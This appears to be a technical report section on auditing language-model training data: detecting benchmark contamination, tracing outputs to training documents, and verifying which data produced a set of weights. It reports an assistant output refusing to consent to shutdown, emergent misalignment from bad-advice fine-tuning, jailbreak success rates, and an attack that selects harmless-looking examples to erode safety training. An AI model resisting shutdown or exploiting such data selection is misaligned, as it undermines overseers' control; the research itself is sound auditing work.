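Anthropic withheld results for MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because many of the images were in the training data and it could not estimate their effect. It reported a score for CharXiv, a chart-reading test, even though it found most of the questions and answers in its corpus. Mythos Preview had done better on 100 altered questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorization contributed little to the score. Both decisions relied on searching the training corpus, which outside auditors usually cannot do.

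### Overlap matching and marker strings

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by overlap matching, such as the 13-gram search that Vollmer used. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes a two-step rule that starts with the same kind of search. If a training document shares a run of 13 tokens with a test item, a program finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. It removes the document if this series makes up at least 60% of the text.

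Suppose a test question is 40 tokens long and the program calculates the percentage from the question's length. The table shows how the rule would treat four documents.

| Training document | Longest shared run | Tokens in the same order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one token changed in the middle | 20 | 39 of 40 (98%) | Removed |
| Different question with the same 15-token instructions | 15 | 18 of 40 (45%) | Kept |
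| Copy with every tenth token changed | 9 | 36 of 40 (90%) | Kept |
| French translation | Almost none | Almost none | Kept |

The copy with every tenth token changed would easily exceed the 60% threshold, but the program never calculates its percentage because no run reaches 13 tokens. For the same reason, the program would miss an exact copy of a question shorter than 13 tokens. Requiring a shorter run would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag many harmless documents that share a common phrase, and no minimum length would catch a good translation.

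Li's filter removed 23 documents and kept almost three million. Li rightly describes it as "not a proof of zero contamination". Its recall is unknown, and it covered only the second stage of pretraining, 3 billion of the model's 13 billion tokens. Anyone making a contamination claim should therefore also state which training stages the search covered.

A marker string, also called a canary, is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and discard those files. An auditor with the corpus can search for the exact code, so a claim that these files were excluded is one of the easiest exclusion claims to check. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for marker strings and password-protecting published test sets.

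The marker is useful only while it stays attached to the questions. Someone who paraphrases, translates or quotes a question on a forum will probably leave the marker out. Markers also could not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the bug reports and fixes were on GitHub before anyone made a benchmark from them.

An outsider can also use a marker, by asking a model to complete the code. A model is very unlikely to guess a long random code, so a correct answer shows that a document containing it was in the training data. That document may have been a web page about the marker rather than the test file.

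### Membership inference and false accusations

Without access to the corpus, an auditor has to look for traces of the benchmark in the model's behaviour. Membership inference usually relies on the fact that models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other text. The simplest measure is perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*L*) Σ log *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to token *t* after reading the tokens before it. Low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data. Another common measure, Min-K%, uses only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict.

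These measures make many mistakes on pretraining data. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested them using scientific papers and Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a public training corpus. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.534, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen papers, it caught only 4.2% of those in the training data. If an auditor used this threshold on 1,000 papers, 100 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about four papers and wrongly flag about nine, so about two thirds of the flagged papers would not have been in the training data.

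Early studies reported much better results because of how they chose their examples. They often took texts from before a model's training cutoff as members (texts in the training data) and newer texts as non-members. The two groups then mention different events and dates, so a program can tell them apart without using the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2025), Das, Zhang and Tramèr wrote such programs, which outperformed the published methods on several of the field's standard test sets. When Duan and colleagues (2024) drew members and non-members from the same sources, most methods did little better than guessing.

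Larger studies in 2025 found a real but weak signal of whether a text was in a model's training data. Hayes and colleagues trained comparison models of up to one billion parameters to learn how a text's presence in the training data changes a model's predictions. Their method achieved an AUROC below 0.7 in practical settings, and few outsiders could afford to use it. Puerto and colleagues found that methods that fail on single passages can work when the auditor combines evidence from long documents or whole collections.

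Even a more accurate test needs a known false positive rate, which is the probability that a text would score above the threshold if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this rate directly would require retraining the model without the text. An auditor can instead score texts that the model is known not to have seen and count how many pass the threshold. Without such texts, the auditor cannot put any limit on the rate, because a text the model never saw may still score highly if it is easy to predict.

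The non-members must also resemble the suspect texts. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real conversations between patients and doctors and compared these with similar conversations written by ChatGPT. The test wrongly indicated that the ChatGPT conversations were the training data, so in a dispute, a trainer who had used the real ones would have looked innocent. They think the test failed because the synthetic text was simpler and easier to predict. The error was largest when they paraphrased the real conversations before training.

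Benchmark makers can prepare good non-members in advance. If they write 2,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret, the two halves should differ only by chance and in whether the model could have been trained on them. They can also publish a marker string chosen at random from 1,000 candidates and keep the other 999 secret. If the model was not trained on the published marker, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the marker would be the most predictable of the candidates to the model.

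### A test based on the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks that are already public. Its test doesn't need examples known to be absent from the training data. Instead, it uses the fact that many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has not been exposed to the file should not systematically assign higher probability to the published order than to other orders.

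The auditor first calculates the log-probability that the model gives to the whole benchmark in its published order. The auditor then shuffles the questions *m* times and repeats the calculation for each shuffle. Without exposure, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among these *m* + 1 orderings. This gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had no exposure:

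*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (*m* + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the published order, *p* = 1/1,000. The topic, difficulty, date and style of the questions cannot explain the result, because every shuffle contains the same questions.

A whole benchmark may be too long for the model to process at once, and hundreds of shuffles are expensive. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into *r* shorter sections. For each section, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of a few shuffles from that of the published order. If *s̄* is the average of these differences and *σ* is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

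*t* = *s̄* / (*σ*/√*r*).

With 50 sections, an average difference of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, *t* is about 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. A preference too small to notice in one section can therefore be strong evidence across 50. In models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose, the method could detect test sets of 1,000 examples that appeared only a few times in the training data.

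The test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. Even a model that has never seen the benchmark may predict an alphabetical list, or one sorted by difficulty, better than a shuffled version. Benchmark makers can avoid this by shuffling the questions before they publish them. The auditor also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The auditor would find no preference for the published order if the developer had shuffled the questions before training, or if the model had seen them scattered across different websites.

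### Methods published in 2026

The order test gives one answer for a whole benchmark. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* presents a method that identifies individual items and limits the average share of false identifications. It compares each suspect item's membership score with the scores of *n* items known not to be in the training data. If *k* of those *n* items score at least as high as the suspect item, its p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The method then estimates how many of the suspect items were in the training data and uses this estimate to adjust the p-values.

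The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries across many tests. With *m* suspect items and a tolerated error share *q*, the auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *r* for which the *r*th value is no more than *rq*/*m*. The auditor then names the first *r* items. For example, with 100 suspect items and a tolerance of 10%, the auditor could name 20 items if the 20th p-value were 0.018, because the limit for that value is 0.02.

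This requires a lot of reference data. Before any adjustment, naming a single item out of 100 requires a p-value of at most 0.001. With *n* unseen items, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the auditor needs at least 999 of them. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular list may contain more errors than the tolerance suggests.

The November 2026 framework of Niu and colleagues covers single documents, whole collections, and lists of suspects that might support legal action. It divides each document into chunks, combines several membership measures for each chunk, and converts the result into a p-value by comparing it with unseen text. The document's score is the average of cot(π*p) over its chunks, which gives great weight to a few strong matches. If one chunk of eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the others have 0.5, the score is about 40. A plain average of the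 p-values would be 0.44, which would hide the strong match.

For a list of suspect documents, the framework uses Benjamini–Hochberg, as the previous method does. For a collection, it tests whether its documents' scores differ from those of unseen documents by more than random regrouping would produce. The table shows the results for collections of 30 to 100 documents, with half of each collection in the training data. The false positive limit applies only to the second column.

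| Data | Members caught at 1% false positives | Collections flagged | Members on the list of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in pretraining | 15.6% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuned for ten passes | 15.2% | 97% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuned for two passes | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

An auditor can often show that a collection was used in training without being able to identify which of its documents were used. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is easier to detect partly because the model trains on it repeatedly. They did not test the framework on a benchmark.

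The framework needs token probabilities, some documents whose status is known, and other unseen documents for calibration. For fine-tuning data, it also needs access to the original model. Niu and colleagues prove that if the calibration scores differ from the ideal by *δ*, the limit on false detections rises by up to *δ*. If *δ* were 0.1, an intended 5% limit could become 15%. When they filled the calibration set with mostly long medical answers, the share of false detections exceeded the 10% target in one setting.

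*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does not need token probabilities. A model is asked to predict the next token of a document twice, first from the document alone and then with extracts from similar documents added to the prompt. The extracts usually help with unfamiliar text but can interfere with text the model has memorised. In one example, the extracts corrected 10 predictions and spoiled 1 in a recent patent, but corrected 2 and spoiled 11 in a patent from the training data.

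Only about a tenth of predictions change, so Lau and colleagues choose 16 promising positions in each document. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.562 to 0.732 for other methods that use only a model's outputs. However, Lau and colleagues acknowledge that differences in date may have helped, because the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data.

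The method did not work on commercial models. Lau and colleagues tried Kimi K2.6, two DeepSeek models and two Claude models. The Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so their results were unreliable. For the other three, datasets the researchers expected to be in the training data scored much like material from 2026. The method also requires users to supply the start of a model's answer, which some providers no longer allow.

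| Method | Access to the model | Reference data | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test | Token probabilities | None | The published order is arbitrary |
| *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* | Membership scores | Known unseen items | Unseen items resemble unseen suspects |
| Niu and colleagues | Token probabilities | Labelled documents and further unseen ones | Calibration documents resemble unseen suspects |
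| Lau and colleagues | Single output tokens | Similar documents, and recent ones as controls | Recent documents are unseen and comparable |

### Why a negative result is weaker

A positive result from a valid test can show that a benchmark, or a close copy of it, was in the training data, but not that the developer put it there on purpose or that its presence raised the model's score. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the benchmark was absent, because the model may have trained on the questions without leaving a trace the test can detect.

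In the audit of commercial models, MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, scored no higher than the recent control material on any of the five models. This is weak evidence that the models had not trained on it. Lau and colleagues point out that capable models already predict such text almost perfectly, so the extracts change few predictions and the method has little to measure. *SWE Atlas* reports a similar check on its own coding tasks, in which the models' solutions bore little resemblance to the reference solutions, but cautions that this does not prove the absence of contamination.

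To support a claim that a benchmark was not in the training data, an auditor can assume that it was and look for evidence against this. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, assume that each question was in the training data of at least one model and accept it as clean only if it looks sufficiently unlike known training items for every model. In a simulation with four models and a 10% limit on contaminated questions, their method selected a set that was 3.8% contaminated. Testing each model separately and keeping the questions that passed every time produced a set that was 36.6% contaminated.

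This method needs known members instead of known non-members, and it is difficult to ensure that they resemble the contaminated questions, as they must. If the known members were popular texts that appeared many times in the training data, a question that appeared once could look clean by comparison.

An auditor who has the training corpus can search it for the benchmark's questions. Without the corpus, testing the model on questions written after training ended is often simpler than proving that older questions were absent. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training cutoff, and reports a score of 97.6%. The auditor still has to trust the developer's cutoff date.

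## Tracing a model's output back to its training data

An auditor with the training corpus can also trace a model's output back to the documents that may explain it. Data attribution methods estimate which training items caused a given output or behaviour. Some search the corpus for the model's exact words, and others estimate how the output would have differed if a document had been left out of training.

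### Searching for the model's exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool highlights phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches the data from every stage of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

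Reading the whole corpus for every answer would be too slow, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from some position to the end. The index lists every suffix in alphabetical order, so a program can find a phrase in about 40 steps by checking the middle of the list and discarding half of what remains each time.

The same search also finds the longest match. Suppose the corpus is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat slept". In the sorted list, the model's phrase would fall between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". One of these neighbours must share the longest opening with the phrase (here "the cat"), so the program needs to compare the phrase with only those two. It runs this search from every position in the answer in parallel.

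The tool then drops any match that lies inside a longer one and keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long phrases with rare words. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely their wording resembles the prompt and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the process took 4.46 seconds per answer, not counting the final ranking. An AI judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

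Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the output or evidence that the output is true. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the tool shows ten of them at random. The model might have written the same sentence without any of them if it had learned the fact from pages that word it differently.

Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupts the match.

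Such an index can show within seconds whether an exact phrase occurs anywhere in the indexed corpus, which makes it excellent for checking a claim that the phrase was excluded. It cannot show whether the corpus contains a particular idea or fact.

### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Influence functions address the causal question more directly by estimating how a model's output would change if the developer removed a given document and trained the model again. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea from statistics to deep learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

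Let *f* be the log-probability that the model gives to the output, *L* its loss on the document (a measure of how badly it predicts the text), and *N* the number of training items. Removing the document changes *f* by approximately

(1/*N*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*.

For each of the model's weights, the gradient ∇*L* gives the rise in the document's loss if that weight increased slightly. The gradient ∇*f* does the same for the output. The Hessian, *H*, describes how steeply the average loss on all the training data rises as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying ∇*L* by the inverse of *H* gives the direction and distance the weights would move without the document. They move further in directions that hardly affect the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying this movement by ∇*f* gives the change in the output.

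For example, suppose a model is a single number fitted to 100 data points whose average is 10. If the loss on each point is half the squared distance, the best value is the average. For a data point of 110, the gradient is 10 − 110 = −100, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing this point changes the model's number by −100/100 = −1. The average without it is actually 890/99, or about 8.99, a change of about −1.01.

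Tracing outputs is much harder for language models, partly because of their size. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and describes each one with much smaller matrices. They also included only one type of layer, which holds most of the weights.

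The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many sets of weights may do equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated a document's effect on weights that have to stay close to their final values instead. They checked their estimates against this narrower effect, not against retraining, which they considered too expensive.

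Finally, calculating ∇*L* for every document would take as much compute as pretraining, and the basic method would repeat this for each output. The team could reduce the compute by preselecting 10,000 passages that shared words with the output, which risked missing passages related only in meaning, or by processing many outputs together on a sample of the corpus. The samples held at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens, but may have missed more influential text elsewhere in the corpus.

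One output they traced came from an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man near death in a desert. These shared few words with the reply, so a tool like OLMoTrace would probably have missed them. The team took such results as a sign that the model was imitating similar behaviour in its training data and not planning for itself.

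No single passage had much effect on the eight outputs that the team examined closely. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. No passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10%. Finding the most influential passage would therefore usually give an auditor only a small part of the explanation.

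### How well the estimates predict retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested influence estimates against actual retraining, using fine-tuning runs small enough to repeat many times:

1. They drew random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, 1% of the examples.
2. For each subset, they trained a model without it and recorded the model's loss on a test question.
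3. They used the attribution method to predict each of these losses.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between predictions and results, where 1 means that the method put them in the right order and 0 means no relationship.

Their own method, MAGIC, doesn't need the Hessian. It works backwards through the training run, one update at a time, to calculate exactly how slightly reducing each example's importance would have changed the final loss. The starting weights and the order of the data stay fixed, so chance differences between runs don't affect the result.

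MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by tracing combinations of outputs and then estimating the results for each output. The table shows how well the methods predicted the effect of removing 1% of the fine-tuning data.

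| Method | Model | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, and a similar approximation called TRAK | Gemma-2B | No better than chance |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, 500 backward passes for 500 outputs | 92 million parameters | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues, 100 passes for 500 outputs | 92 million parameters | 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 passes for 500 outputs | 92 million parameters | 0.39 |

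The exact method, MAGIC, is very accurate, but its tests are small. The 92-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on only 2,048 examples. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because it assumes that the effects of removing examples add up linearly. Nobody has shown that it works for pretraining a large commercial model, where even one backward pass would take several times as much compute as the original training.

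The poor result for EK-FAC is a reason to distrust individual scores in the 2023 study. However, random subsets tend to have similar effects, so this test depends on ranking small differences correctly. An auditor mostly needs to identify the examples with the largest effects, and a rough method may be good enough for that.

### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and collected its answers to 44 questions on other subjects. An AI judge scored the answers, and they used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example had pushed the model towards misaligned answers. They then tried different ways of choosing which 20% of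 the examples to remove, and trained 12 new models for each.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | No significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by the classifier | About 47% |

The classifier result matters most for a training data specification. "Remove the 20% of examples that this classifier rates most harmful" is a precise requirement that an auditor could easily check, but meeting it did not measurably improve safety in this experiment.

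Removing the influential examples also helped only modestly, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Every example in the dataset was bad advice, and even the least influential ones were harmful, so a developer who can recognise such data should exclude all of it. Attribution is more useful for showing that a count of bad examples can mislead. Training on one selection of 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced 20%. Both selections would be rated equally safe under a limit on the percentage of bad examples in the training data.

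The rankings depended heavily on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative correlations for career and education advice. An auditor therefore can't assume that scores from an open model apply to a closed one.

Paulo and colleagues also could not explain why some examples mattered more. The influential ones tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The ranking would be difficult to turn into a written rule for data collectors.

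### Tracing lost safety to harmless-looking data

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's safety training, even when no example looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) searched Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, for those that have this effect.

They calculated a compressed gradient for each example and for 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, using only the last four blocks of layers in a small Qwen model. An example scored highly if training on it would move the weights in much the same direction as training on the unsafe answers. The method leaves out the inverse Hessian, so its scores can rank examples but can't predict how much the model would change. This omission also makes the method fast enough to process all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight processors.

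The team removed the top-scoring 20% and fine-tuned four models on the rest. They then attacked each model with harmful requests, adding text optimised to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
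| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The comparison with random removal is convincing for the three small models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, random removal alone accounted for 2 of the 4.7 points gained. In a second attack, which approaches the harmful subject gradually over a conversation, success rates fell by 3 to 7 points. General abilities mostly stayed about the same.

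The AI judge, which read the text, made little difference to the small models, so the gradients evidently contain information that the judge missed. What that information is remains less clear. The gradient-based filter tended to remove maths solutions that contained failed program runs, and requests to write a simple Python function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. Length alone does not explain the pattern, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only about half of the main subsets. The researchers describe all these patterns as only suggestive. Others could test them much better by using the released data to remove just one of these groups and retrain.

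The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two collections on harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. One removed example was a plain refusal. The scores may therefore partly reflect a shared subject, and a developer who used them without reading the removed examples could discard useful safety data.

Unlike in the bad-advice study, scores from one small model worked for other model families in this study. The two studies measured different behaviours, and Reddy and colleagues found limits to transfer in a separate experiment on insecure code. They tested whether gradients from insecure code were more similar than gradients from secure code to those from a misaligned model's harmful answers. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. An auditor should therefore confirm a ranking by retraining before relying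 on it for a new model.

### What attribution offers an auditor

Attribution is probably most useful for deciding which training examples to read. An auditor can't carefully read 939,343 examples, but can read the 500 that rank highest for an unwanted behaviour and check whether they share a source. If they all came from one supplier or one generating model, the auditor would know which records to request next.

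Attribution can also help test whether a data requirement has any effect on behaviour. The auditor, or the developer under supervision, retrains the model once without the data that the requirement forbids and once without an equal amount of randomly chosen data instead. If the two models behave alike, the requirement may be worth keeping for legal or privacy reasons, but it should not count as evidence in a safety case. Both 2026 studies used this design.

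Tracing cannot show that a kind of data was absent. An influence method scores only the documents it is given, so a document that the developer leaves out of the audit gets no score. Low scores for every document on a subject may mean that the documents had little effect, that many of them had small effects that add up, or that the approximation failed. The auditor also needs an example of the behaviour to start from, so the method cannot trace a hidden behaviour that appears only after a phrase the auditor does not know.

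The access requirements are demanding. Searching for exact text requires only the corpus, while estimating influence also requires the model's weights. MAGIC also requires reproducing the training run, including the order of the data and the model's state at each step. Membership inference requires much less access, but it gives evidence only about whether a text was in the training data, not about its effect.

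### The case for open corpora

These requirements support the argument that only an open corpus allows a full audit. Hohensinner and colleagues write that researchers can investigate how a model's knowledge relates to its sources only if developers disclose both the weights and the data. Paulo and colleagues used public datasets and open models, as did Reddy and colleagues, so others can repeat their work. Outsiders cannot rerun the searches in Anthropic's 2023 study of much larger models.

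Openness also lets people ask questions the developer did not anticipate. A contracted auditor usually checks a list of claims within a fixed time, whereas anyone can examine a public corpus for years. An outsider with a new method found what LAION-5B's makers had missed.

However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content in the training data easier to find. A developer that publishes a corpus containing such material may be sued by copyright holders or harm the people the material describes.

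Attribution also creates a risk of misuse, because an attacker can use the same ranking to select the examples a defender would remove. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which He and colleagues used gradients to select 100 harmless-looking examples. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. A service that screens customers' fine-tuning data for harmful content might well accept such a set.

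A full audit requires complete access to the corpus, but the corpus need not be public. Liu and colleagues note that any provider holding its model's full training data could run OLMoTrace on it. A commercial developer could therefore host an index and let approved auditors search it, without handing over the documents in bulk. Fewer independent readers would examine the data than if it were public, but the developer would avoid most of the legal and misuse risks of releasing it. The auditor would still need evidence that the indexed documents were the ones used to train the model.

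## Proving which data produced a set of weights

A developer could show an auditor one corpus and train the model on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a given set of weights. The procedure should almost always accept a true report of the data and reject a false one.

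The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Researchers have proposed methods that need less, all of which begin with the developer locking the data so that nobody can change it later.

### Fixing a corpus with a hash tree

A developer can commit to a corpus by publishing a single hash of it before training, but an auditor would then need the entire corpus to check one document. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing each document separately and combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

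Suppose four documents have the hashes 12, 47, 83 and 30, and the rule for combining a left number *x* with a right number *y* is to keep the last two digits of 3*x* + 5*y*.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine documents 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 5 × 47 = 271 | 71 |
| Combine documents 3 and 4 | 3 × 83 + 5 × 30 = 399 | 99 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 71 + 5 × 99 = 708 | 08 (the root) |

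The developer publishes only the root, 08. To show later that document 3 was in the corpus, the developer hands over that document and the numbers 30 and 71. The auditor hashes the document to get 83, combines it with 30 to get 99, and combines 71 with 99 to get 08. If the developer had altered the document so that its hash became 84, the root would have been 23.

Two-digit hashes would be easy to forge, so real ones usually have 256 bits. For a corpus of a billion documents, the auditor needs only 30 extra hashes, less than a kilobyte, to check any one of them. The root shows that the developer had settled on these documents by a certain date, but not that the developer trained the model on them.

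### Re-running selected parts of the training

Choi and colleagues ask the developer to keep a transcript of the training run, which the auditor then tests to check whether the data produced the weights.

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, adds a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. Public random number generators use this seed to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become a validation set, which the developer keeps out of training.
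3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the order, and runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints. The auditor then re-runs the training for any suspicious segments and for some chosen at random.

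The seed makes it hard for a trainer to invent a different dataset afterwards. Changing one character in one document produces an unrelated seed, and so different starting weights and a different data order, which would not fit the saved checkpoints. Earlier schemes, designed to prove who owned a model, let the trainer choose the starting weights and data order, and other researchers found ways to forge the records those schemes relied on.

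Even an honest re-run won't reproduce a checkpoint exactly, because chips round numbers differently. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that even two repetitions of the same updates gradually drift apart. Starting from a saved checkpoint limits the drift to one segment of training, but the auditor must still allow some difference.

Let *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ be the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and let *Ŵ*ᵢ be the weights that the auditor gets by re-running it. The auditor accepts the segment if

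‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / [½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)] < *ε*.

The numerator is the distance between the two end points, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 100 units in both runs and ended 2 units apart, the error is 0.02. A very small tolerance *ε* would reject honest developers because of hardware noise, while a larger one could let small changes to the data go undetected. Fixing the order of every operation, as the Open-1B team did, removes the need for a tolerance but slows training.

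### Testing for recent memorisation

Re-running a segment costs as much as training it did, so the auditor needs a cheaper test for the rest. Choi and colleagues found that models briefly overfit the data they have just trained on. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on *d*).

The test uses the change in memorisation over a segment:

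Δ*M* = *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the average validation loss is 3.20 before a segment and 3.18 after it, while the loss on one document falls from 3.21 to 3.10. Memorisation of that document, which is the average validation loss minus the document's loss, rises from −0.01 to 0.08, a change of 0.09. A document in the segment should usually show a larger change than one from elsewhere in the training data.

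The auditor samples items from the segment and counts how many have a change above the median for all the training data. If the claimed order were false, about half the sampled items would be above the median, and the probability of finding 65 or more out of 100 above it would be only about 0.002.

The same measure gives an estimate of how much of the claimed data the developer left out. The auditor looks at the low end of the range, for example at changes as small as those of the lowest tenth of the validation set. Let *q* be the share of validation items in this low group and *f* the share of the claimed training items in it. Items that the developer secretly left out should behave like validation items, since the model trained on neither. If the developer left out a share *κ* of the segment, those items alone contribute about *κq* to *f*, so *f* ≥ *κq*, and

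*κ* ≤ *f*/*q*.

If 2% of the claimed items fall in the low group, compared with 10% of the validation items, the developer left out at most about 20% of the segment. The true figure may be zero, so the auditor would re-run the segment before accusing the developer.

### Which false reports the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also found the memorisation effect in three Pythia models with up to one billion parameters, for which the exact order of the training data is public. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

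They then simulated several kinds of false report.

| False report | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two separate training runs joined and presented as one | An unusually large jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Made-up checkpoints | The expected memorisation was missing, even with only 1% of the data checked |
| Undisclosed data added to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by re-running the segment |
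| Some of the claimed data left out | A higher estimate of the share left out, which a re-run can confirm |

The low-compute tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting the segments that the auditor re-runs. The auditor calculates losses for four samples, each 1% the size of the training data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same item, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3.

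The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which items to test. The auditor can still check the size of the weight changes and re-run segments of the training. Suppose the developer added data to nine of the 18 segments and the auditor re-ran three at random, using a sixth of the compute of the original training. If re-running an affected segment always exposes the addition, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of catching it. If only one segment contained added data, the chance would be 17%.

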